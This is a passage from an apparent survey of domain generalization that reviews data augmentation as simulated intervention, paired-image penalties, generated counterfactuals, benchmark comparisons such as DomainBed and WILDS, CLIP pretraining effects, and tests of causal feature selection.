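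Most of this theory doesn't require knowing which variable was intervened on, but it can matter which datasets share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to a relabeling of the variables. Since the hidden variables are unlabeled anyway, this relabeling loses no information. RepLIn does require the target's identity, because it determines which of two labeled representations to protect from the other.

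### Recovery is not robustness

A network that recovers the hidden variables can still make fragile predictions. Suppose it separates the shape of a cow from the background perfectly. A classifier trained with ERM on these two features will still rely on the background if the background predicts the label better in the training pictures. Someone has to specify which feature to ignore or use a method that finds stable features. Recovering the variables makes such methods easier to apply. Invariant causal prediction, for instance, can test named variables but not pixels.

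Robust prediction doesn't require recovering the underlying variables. Sreekumar and Boddeti point out that their representations serve only to predict, so losing other information is acceptable. A representation used to predict pneumonia can discard the patient's posture and the scanner settings, whereas an autoencoder has to keep both to reconstruct the whole image. The theorems would also require interventions on posture and scanner settings to separate them from everything else, and nobody has a complete list of such variables for ordinary photographs.

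## Can edited or generated examples stand in for real interventions?

Interventional data tend to be scarce, but existing examples are often easy to edit. A photographer who can't move a camel onto grass can paste grass behind it in a photo, or have an image generator do so. The edited photo can serve as interventional data if the edit has the same effect as the real intervention would.

### When does an edit count as an intervention?

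Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, stated this condition precisely. In their causal graph, the label $y$ produces some features $h_y$ of an image, such as the animal's shape. The environment $d$ produces other features $h_d$, such as the colors of the landscape. A hidden common cause, such as the country, links $y$ and $d$ and so makes $h_d$ spurious. Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the examples. It simulates an intervention on $h_d$ if

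$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f_X(h_d, h_y)\big) = f_X\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y\big)$$

where $f_X$ produces the image and $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ replaces the landscape features with random ones. Editing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the landscape before taking it. For example, rotating a scanned digit by a random angle is equivalent to turning the paper before scanning it.

The edit therefore has to change the spurious feature and leave the features that the label produces intact. The new value also has to be independent of the label. In the training data of Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, and shape 75%. Recoloring every digit by coin toss lowers the agreement for color to 50%, as a hard intervention would. Switching the color of only 20% of the digits lowers it to

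$$0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 71\%$$

Color is still informative, so this is a soft intervention. But the odds from shape are now 3 to 1, compared with about 2.4 to 1 from color, so the best guess follows shape whenever the two disagree.

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) shows that augmentation acts as a soft intervention when it doesn't affect the outcome, and that it reduces bias when it acts along spurious features. For example, adding artificial noise with variance $s$ to the liver damage blood test readings during training gives the test a weight of $1/(2+s)$, or 0.25 at $s = 2$. This is also the best weight for calibration errors with the same variance.

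Akbar and colleagues go further by treating the random part of the augmentation somewhat like an instrumental variable. Artificial noise can't affect the liver, so a prediction that varies with it must rely on something other than a cause. Their loss penalizes such variation and gives the ordinary loss a weight $\alpha$. In this example, the blood test's weight becomes $1/(2 + s + s/\alpha)$. At $s = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 0.04, the same as adding eleven times as much noise.

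### Choosing which augmentations to use

Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations from a list that includes rotation, translation, flips and changes of hue, brightness and contrast:

1. Split the images from the training environments into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each augmentation, train a network on augmented images to predict the environment, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
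3. Select the augmentation with the lowest accuracy, along with any others whose accuracy is not significantly different.

An augmentation that makes the environment hard to identify has presumably removed features the environment produces. ERM then trains the network for the real task with the selected augmentations. The table gives accuracy on environments not used in training. Rotated MNIST contains digits at four angles, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

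| Dataset | Selected | ERM | ERM with selected augmentations | ERM with all augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Hue, translation | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Ilse and colleagues used no test data to choose the augmentations, yet their result on Colored MNIST is close to the 75% limit for a stable predictor and well above the scores of IRM and V-REx. But someone had already put the right edit for each MNIST dataset on the list they chose from.

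Colored MNIST also provides little signal for the selection procedure because its two training environments differ only slightly. Shape and color agree in 65% of the images in one and 70% in the other. If the environments are equally large, even the best possible classifier can identify an image's environment only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This may explain why the procedure also selected translation, which has no effect on color.

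The procedure doesn't check whether an augmentation damages the features needed for the label. On PACS, random rotation alone caused a drastic drop in accuracy. A rotated giraffe is still a giraffe, but the network had relied on giraffes usually standing upright, so keeping the label correct is not enough. Sometimes an edit also makes the label wrong. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) note in *Not Just Pretty Pictures* that a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9.

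Edited examples may still be useful when the edits damage some stable features. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five spurious and five stable dimensions. Adding noise to at least three of the spurious dimensions gave a lower test error than ERM, even when the noise also affected stable dimensions.

### Comparing pictures of the same object

An edited copy contains more information if the algorithm knows which picture it came from. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group training images that share a label $Y$ and an identifier $\mathrm{ID}$, such as the person shown or the original from which the copies were made. They then minimize

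$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\theta(X) \mid Y, \mathrm{ID}\big)\big]$$

The second term, the conditional variance penalty, is the average squared distance between each prediction and the mean prediction for its group. Images without a partner contribute only to the ordinary loss.

In the blood-test example, a group could be several readings from one patient. Exposure and liver damage are the same across these readings, so the predictions differ only because of noise in the test. The best weight on the test is then $1/(2+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 2$ gives the same weight as adding artificial noise with variance 2. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove more generally that, in a partially linear model, a penalty of $\lambda$ minimizes the worst-case error when the variance of the noise in the spurious features grows by up to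 $\lambda$ times its training value.

One of their experiments shows why the pairing matters. A network had to detect glasses in celebrity portraits. In training, the pictures with glasses had stronger JPEG compression, a difference a person would barely notice. ERM had an error rate of 2% on new pictures with the same pattern and 65% when the pictures without glasses had the stronger compression. With 5,000 of the 20,000 training images grouped by person, the penalty gave an error rate of 13% on the first test and 28% on the second.

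Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen then paired 5,000 pictures with copies at a different compression level. The penalty lowered the error rate on the reversed pattern to 13%, but ERM trained on the same images did about as badly as before. Every copy showed glasses and was compressed, so compression still predicted glasses. The edit changed the spurious feature, but not independently of the label. The penalty still worked because it compares each picture only with its own copy.

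A small number of pairs can be enough. In stick-figure drawings where children moved a lot and adults stood still, 50 pairs among 20,000 training images reduced the error rate on drawings with the reverse pattern from 41% to 9%.

Grouping by person has the advantage that nobody needs to name the spurious feature. With 321 unedited portraits of 10 people, it reduced the error in detecting glasses from 25% to 17%. However, the penalty can't remove a feature that stays the same in all of a person's pictures, such as a room where they were all taken.

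*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of pictures to change the training step. The two pictures in a pair differ only in a known spurious attribute, and the pairs can amount to less than 3% of the training data. One update brings the two pictures' internal representations closer together while keeping those of different classes apart. Another update lowers the ordinary loss. If the two pictures still receive different predictions in too many pairs, the algorithm shrinks the second update to a fraction of the first one's size. The method doesn't need training examples that contradict the shortcut, because the pairs provide that information.

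### Generating new combinations

Image generators can produce combinations that are missing from the training data, such as cows on sand, which reweighting can't supply. But an ordinary generator may also fail to produce them. Sauer and Geiger (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Generative Networks* that a standard autoencoder can't produce a green zero if every zero in its training data is red.

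They therefore build a generator from separate mechanisms for an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape mechanism outputs a mask $m$, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. A fixed rule combines it with a texture $f$ and a background $b$:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. During training, all three mechanisms receive the same class, and their combined image has to match one from a pretrained generator. Additional losses keep their roles separate. For instance, the background mechanism has to produce images in which a pretrained network finds no prominent object.

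After training, the shape, texture and background mechanisms each receive an independently drawn class, so an image could show an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry on an underwater background. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow a billion combinations. Sauer and Geiger train a classifier with a separate output to predict each mechanism's class. The shape output can't rely on texture or background, because their classes are drawn independently of the shape's. Sauer and Geiger report better out-of-distribution robustness on MNIST variants and ImageNet, with a marginal loss of ordinary accuracy.

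The division into shape, texture and background is an assumption about which features exist. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the design doesn't extend to an unknown number of factors. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* adds that the method can be computationally demanding, although Sauer and Geiger trained it on a single graphics card by starting from pretrained models. The generator also can't determine which factor should define the label. For example, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether gray is integral to being an elephant, and the answer depends on the task.

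Text-to-image generators let researchers describe an intervention in words. Yuan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to edit training images, then trained classifiers by ERM on both the originals and the edited versions. In each test, the originals came from one domain, such as photographs, and the test images came from others, such as sketches. With a ResNet-50, accuracy over four benchmarks was 5 points higher than with the best conventional augmentation, which was only 1.1 points better than ERM without augmentation.

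This is a large gain, but the simplest prompts name the test domain, as in "a sketch of an elephant". In domain generalization, the test domain is normally unknown during training. Yuan and colleagues also found that images retrieved from the generator's own training data were competitive in several cases. Part of the benefit may therefore come from access to a huge image collection rather than from changing one feature while holding the others fixed.

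### Repainting the background

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, combine generated backgrounds with the idea of comparing pictures of the same object. Their method has five steps:

1. Detect the object in each training image and compute a mask of its outline.
2. Have a diffusion model repaint everything outside the mask, following prompts for four different backgrounds.
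3. Paste the original object back with softened edges, and discard any image in which the detector no longer finds it.
4. Train the network to give two variants of the same picture similar representations, compared with variants of other pictures.
5. Fine-tune it for classification, first with equal group weights and then with Group DRO.

They tested it on Waterbirds, MetaShift and their version of NICO++. In MetaShift, the training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test images show both on or near shelves. The NICO++ images show foxes and wolves, with autumn scenes and dim light appearing only in the validation and test sets. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

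| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5% | 61.3 ± 3.4% | 74.9 ± 1.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 76.1 ± 1.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 ± 0.4% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 87.3 ± 3.9% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4 ± 0.4% | 78.3 ± 1.6% | 84.9 ± 3.2% |
| Repainted backgrounds | 92.5 ± 0.3% | 81.7 ± 2.2% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

Decompose-and-Compose is an earlier method that recombines parts of existing images. The new method scores highest on all three datasets. It leads the next-best method by 3.4 points on MetaShift, but by only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++, which is less than the variation between runs. Retraining the last layer does about as well on those two datasets without generating any images. The NICO++ test is still fairer than prompting for the test domain would have been, because Yadav and colleagues deliberately left autumn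 and dim light out of their prompts.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time on Waterbirds:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% |
| No training on pairs of variants | 89.6% |
| No initial period with equal group weights | 87.7% |
| Same learning rate for all layers | 85.8% |

Without training on pairs, the method applies Group DRO to the generated images and scores 2 points below plain Group DRO. This supports Yadav and colleagues' claim that adding generated images is not enough. But the largest drop comes from changing the learning rates, which is unrelated to interventions. Yadav and colleagues don't report a version with the same fine-tuning and no generated images, so it is unclear how much the repainted backgrounds contribute.

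The group labels may be part of the problem. According to the paper, each generated image gets the background label that matches its prompt. Two of the four Waterbirds prompts describe land, so the generated dataset should have about 2,200 waterbirds on land. The paper lists 280, exactly five times the original 56, which is the count we would expect if every variant kept its source image's label. If training used those labels, they were wrong for half the generated images, which would hurt Group DRO's performance.

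Generated images can also introduce a new shortcut. For MetaShift, the paper describes repainting pictures of each class with the other's usual background, so cats appear outdoors and dogs indoors. If these were the only variants, every real outdoor scene would contain a dog and every generated one a cat. A network that could distinguish real from generated scenes could then classify the training images without using the animal. The compression experiment shows that networks can detect traces that people barely see. Applying the same edits to every class, as in the Waterbirds prompts, avoids this shortcut.

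### Editing text

Text can be edited in the same two ways as images, by changing the spurious feature or by changing the features that determine the label. Suppose most reviews of horror films in a training set are negative, so a classifier learns to associate the word "horror" with negative reviews. An editor could reverse the verdict of each review with as few changes as possible and add the new version to the training set with the opposite label. Each genre then appears equally often with both labels, so the word "horror" alone no longer predicts the label.

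Such pairs can also teach the classifier to ignore valid evidence. If the editor changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" but overlooks "I went back to see it twice", that phrase appears with both labels too. The classifier then learns not to rely on it, even though it is strong evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

The same reasoning applies to reward models, which score answers to train a language model. If the people who compared answers usually chose the longer one, a reward model could learn to favor length. Pairs that differ only in length would counteract this, but they are hard to write because a longer version adds either information or padding, and a careful reader might reasonably prefer one version on those grounds. Changes of format, such as turning a list into a paragraph, are safer when readers have no reason to care about the format.

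### When nobody knows the spurious feature

Most of these edits require someone to know which feature to change. *ASPIRE* (2023) tries to identify it automatically. It removes objects from training images, or replaces the background, and checks whether a classifier makes a mistake. If so, it marks what it removed as a plausible spurious feature. It then adapts an image generator to the edited pictures and produces new training images without that feature. Prompting an existing generator would be easier, but according to the paper, such generators have spurious correlations of their own.

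A mistake after an edit is ambiguous because the classifier may have relied on the missing object for a good reason, or the edit may have left traces that caused the error. This search is also limited to things that one can name and cut out of a picture, which excludes many differences between cameras or hospitals.

For language models, Lopez-Paz proposes that the model itself suggest what to vary. His procedure tests an answer when someone asks a question, rather than changing how the model is trained:

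1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to the question.
2. Have it answer the question once under each of them.
3. Ask it what is invariant across these answers, and return only that.
4. If the answers have nothing in common, decline to answer.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives could be a rheumatologist's, a hematologist's and an endocrinologist's. Self-consistency, an existing technique, also compares several answers, but it samples them all from the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz hopes that written reasoning will make the comparison more informative than it is for classifiers, because the reasoning may reveal that the model answered "waterbird" only because the image contained water. This would help only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

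Lopez-Paz presents no experiments for this proposal and acknowledges its main weakness, which is that different prompts to one model are not independent sources. If the training text repeats a false claim often enough, the model may give the same wrong answer from every perspective, and the procedure would accept it. Detecting such an error would require other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments. Using too many perspectives causes the opposite problem, since whatever their answers have in common may be too vague to be useful.

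## Do these methods beat ordinary training on unseen domains?

The papers that propose these methods often test them on data with a known spurious feature, and each one tunes its own method and the baselines in its own way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods under equal conditions on more ordinary data. They built a testbed called DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets:

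| Dataset | What differs between environments |
|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often color agrees with the label |
| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digits |
| VLCS | Which of four older photo collections an image came from |
| PACS | Style: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| Office-Home | Style: art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| Terra Incognita | The location of a wildlife camera |
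| DomainNet | Style: six kinds, from photographs to quick drawings |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on all seven datasets. The algorithms were ERM, IRM, Group DRO (with environments as groups), four methods that match feature distributions across environments, one that blends images from different environments, and one based on meta-learning. They held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

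### Three ways to choose a network

Someone then has to choose one of the 20 networks without knowing how it will do in the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules:

- **Training-environment validation:** hold out a fifth of the data from each training environment, and choose the network with the highest accuracy on those held-out data.
- **Leave-one-environment-out:** for each setting, train several networks, each without one of the training environments, and test each network on the environment it missed. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy and retrain it on all the training environments.
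- **Oracle:** choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, because it requires the data that should be unavailable.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
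| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, and MMD matches their distributions using a more general measure. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule.

IRM trails ERM under the first two rules and leads it slightly under the oracle. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about 69% under the oracle and ERM about 71%. MMD's two leads over ERM also become small deficits without Colored MNIST.

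Under training-environment validation, IRM loses its advantage over ordinary training on Colored MNIST, and both score about 52%. When the test environment is the one with reversed colors, color agrees with the label in 85% of the held-out training images, while shape agrees in only 75%. A network that ignores color therefore scores about 10 points lower in validation than one that follows it, so it isn't selected. Leaving one environment out for validation doesn't help, because the dataset has only three environments. With one used for testing and another for validation, each network trains on a single environment, so it can't learn that the relationship between color and label changes.

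The 52% is an average over three test environments. ERM should score about 10% when tested on the reversed environment. In the other two tests, the reversed environment is part of the training data, so color agrees with the label in only 45% to 50% of the combined training examples, and ERM should learn shape and approach 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%. One sufficiently different training environment is therefore enough to make ordinary training ignore color.

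Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to select a model. They also find that their ERM networks outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% to 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% to 65.5%). They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from the same changes.

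### Real shifts in WILDS

Testing a network trained on photographs with sketches is odd, since anyone who needed to classify sketches could label a few. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose shifts that arise in practice, and compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The table omits a tenth dataset, on detecting wheat heads, because they didn't run CORAL or IRM on it. Scores are accuracies unless the row gives another measure, and higher is always better.

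| Task and shift | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, new cameras (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumor slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules, new structures (average precision) | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
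| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries (correlation) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews, new users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

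All three methods clearly beat ERM on the comments, the only dataset in the table with a pure subpopulation shift. Group DRO gained 14 points there but remained far below the in-distribution score. On the other datasets, the only gain over ERM was CORAL's 1.8 points on wildlife photos, and IRM sometimes did much worse than ERM. Scores on tumor slides vary by 6 to 8 points between runs of the same method, so the ranking on that dataset is unreliable.

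Poor model selection is a less convincing explanation for the weak results here than in DomainBed. Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on validation data that differed from both the training and test data. For the wildlife photos, for instance, the validation images came from cameras absent from both. Selecting on these images doesn't automatically favor features that work only at the training cameras, yet IRM's score was still half of ERM's.

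Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a larger comparison, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets and varied three kinds of shift separately: spurious correlation, attribute values that are rare in training, and attribute values that are missing from it. Data augmentation and ImageNet pretraining often gave large gains over ERM. When the label correlated with a spurious attribute, the most consistent method was an image-translation network that changes the attribute and keeps the rest of the picture. Methods such as IRM and CORAL helped on some datasets and shifts, but no method was best in every case, and Wiles and colleagues found no easy way to tell in advance which one to use.

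They present this as progress that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had missed. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as ordinary training, because the ERM networks in DomainBed already used pretraining and augmentation on every dataset except the two made from MNIST.

### Averaging the weights

Some of the larger gains on DomainBed since 2020 have come from a change that has nothing to do with environments. Instead of keeping the network's parameters $\theta_T$ from the last training step, one keeps their average over many steps:

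$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T - T_0}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T} \theta_t$$

The usual explanation is that averaging finds a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. A shift in the data that moves the loss surface slightly should then do less harm. Model parameter averaging (MPA) starts averaging after a fixed number of steps, while SWAD uses the validation loss on the training environments to decide when to start and stop.

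In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared both with other methods on five DomainBed datasets. All the networks started from a version of CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP gives an image and its caption similar representations, so it can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name whose representation is closest ("zero-shot" in the table). CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to its original weights and outputs. The networks in the last row also trained on data from the test environment.

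| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5% | 85.4% | 97.0% | 33.2% | 82.4% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 50.5% | 75.0% | 85.2% | 39.0% | 77.9% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 50.6% | 73.2% | 83.2% | 39.6% | 78.5% | 65.0% |
| SWAD | 57.9% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 49.0% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| MPA | 58.9% | 82.0% | 94.3% | 50.7% | 82.3% | 73.6% |
| CLIPood | 63.6% | 88.3% | 96.8% | 58.5% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
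| Trained on the test environment too | 70.4% | 86.2% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Weight averaging raised ERM's average by 7 to 8 points, while CORAL, which uses environment labels to match features, scored slightly below ERM. These gains may be somewhat inflated because Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's authors recommended instead of tuning every method equally. A poorly tuned ERM baseline has exaggerated gains in this field before.

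On PACS and Office-Home, the best methods now match or exceed a network trained on the test environment, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On Terra Incognita, however, CLIPood trails such a network by 34 points. The pictures there therefore contain enough information to identify the animals, but training on pictures from other camera sites doesn't produce a network that uses it.

### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

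Zero-shot CLIP averages 71.5% without training on any images from these datasets. The best average on the same five datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments was about 64%, under training-environment validation. Pretraining thus adds 7 points before any domain generalization method is applied. Fine-tuning with ERM then loses most of that gain, which helps explain why methods that keep the network close to its pretrained weights do so well.

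Teterwak and colleagues examined which test images benefit. For each image $I$ with correct class name $T$, they computed the cosine similarity of CLIP's two representations before any fine-tuning:

$$\text{alignment}(I, T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than how closely the image resembled one in the pretraining data. Accuracy could be almost zero at low alignment and was close to perfect at high alignment. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. They then split the rest at a score of 0.21.

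| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MPA | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test environment too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Poorly aligned images are harder for every method, including the one trained on the test environment, so the raw drop overstates the dependence on pretraining. The gap to that method, shown in the last row, is a fairer measure. For CLIPood it is 6 points on well-aligned images and 19 on poorly aligned ones. Without the Terra Incognita dataset, these gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit features learned in pretraining and learn few new general ones from the training environments. The choice of method still matters on poorly aligned images, where CLIPood beats ERM by 10 points.

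In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that, on the older benchmarks, pretrained weights leak information about the test environment. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, has already learned from pictures much like the photographs in PACS or Office-Home. To test this, they compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

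| Test images | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | ImageNet with labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | ImageNet with labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | ImageNet with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average | Images without labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

When the test images were photographs, adapting the whole network to the training environments was no better than training only the last layer. On sketches, which look very different from ImageNet, it added 31 points of accuracy. In most cases, the closer a test environment was to ImageNet, the better last-layer training did relative to adapting the whole network. High accuracy on such photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything stable from the training environments.

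The comparison in the last row is weaker evidence. Fine-tuning the whole network now helps, which Yu and colleagues take to mean that pretraining without labels leaks less. But features learned without labels may instead be less suitable for a linear classifier. With one such pretraining method, last-layer training reached only 11.8% on Office-Home, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 34.2%.

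The other leak they describe is model selection. Even researchers who follow DomainBed's rules may have narrowed their range of hyperparameters after looking at test results. On two large datasets, Yu and colleagues found that selecting models on the test environment instead of the training environments improved results by 0.07 to 1.26 points, which is about as large as the differences between methods in DomainBed. Requiring one network to serve three test environments reduced this gain by 35% to 79%, because settings that suit one environment by luck are less likely to suit all three. They recommend testing each network on several environments, and either pretraining it without labels or not pretraining it at all. When they reran ten methods under these rules, the rankings changed.

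Pretraining is a legitimate way to build a working classifier. The objection is that pretraining makes a method harder to judge by its benchmark score.

Pretraining may itself be a form of learning from many environments. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets with controlled mixes of styles and objects, and found that a diverse mix was essential for recognizing objects in an entirely new style. The models trained on a diverse mix succeeded without a penalty for unstable features. This fits the Colored MNIST calculation, where a sufficiently different environment made ERM ignore color.

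Recent gains over well-tuned fine-tuning are small. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), a new method raised a CLIP model's average accuracy across three datasets from 77.0% to 78.1%. According to the paper, the standard benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

### Text from several sources

Environment labels have proved more useful for text classifiers, though mainly through resampling. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the relation between a text's source and its label changes. For example, a clinic might at first send mostly notes that mention drug abuse, because they were selected for a study, and later send ordinary notes. The researchers trained classifiers on data in which 80% of the texts from one source and 20% from the other had a positive label,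 then reversed these shares for testing.

The table gives worst-group accuracy after the reversal on two sets of medical notes and one set of online posts. Each method's result is the average of five runs, using whichever of 16 random hyperparameter settings had the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Drug abuse notes | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
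| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Making the label independent of the source in the training data gained 7 to 8 points over ERM, while IRM gained 2 and Group DRO gained none. Better model selection wouldn't have closed ERM's gap, because its accuracy on the reversed data never approached its accuracy on the original distribution during training.

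This test suits resampling well because both sources appear in the training data, each has examples of both labels, and only the link between source and label changes. A text from a third source could differ in ways that no reweighting of the first two would reveal.

### Do causal features carry over better?

In images and text, the network has to find the stable features. In tables of named variables, a researcher can select the causes of the label by hand, which allows a more direct test of the theory. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments, such as different population groups.

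They used published research, information from government institutions and the advice of a medical practitioner to classify the features. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the classes were:

| Class | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
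| Arguably causal | Causal, or plausibly affects the label even if the reverse is also possible | The above, plus obesity, diet, current smoking, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

Nastl and Hardt then trained standard models, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, on each set of features and on all the available features. They tuned each method with 50 trials and selected models by validation accuracy in the training environments. The main results are based on 42,000 trained models.

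In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to the margin of error. Models with only the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. In 7 tasks, the models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

In 7 tasks, the models that used all the features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new environment. The causal models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, because they always predicted the majority label. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.

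Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that search for stability automatically. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and three related methods, and none of these five methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one, which fits the method's tendency to return the empty set.

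To check whether they had misclassified some features, the researchers removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Almost none of these did significantly better than using all the features. The exception was a task about predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't support relying on causal features.

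Testing random subsets of features is a thorough check only for tasks with few features. The task on lead exposure in children has 7 features and 128 subsets, so 500 draws would cover nearly all of them. The diabetes task has 25 features and more than 33 million subsets.

### Were the chosen causes stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether the causal features were stable. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, Machlanski and colleagues looked at Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between environments. The relation changed most for several of the features labeled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty with seeing in the public health coverage task.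 It hardly changed for many of the other features.

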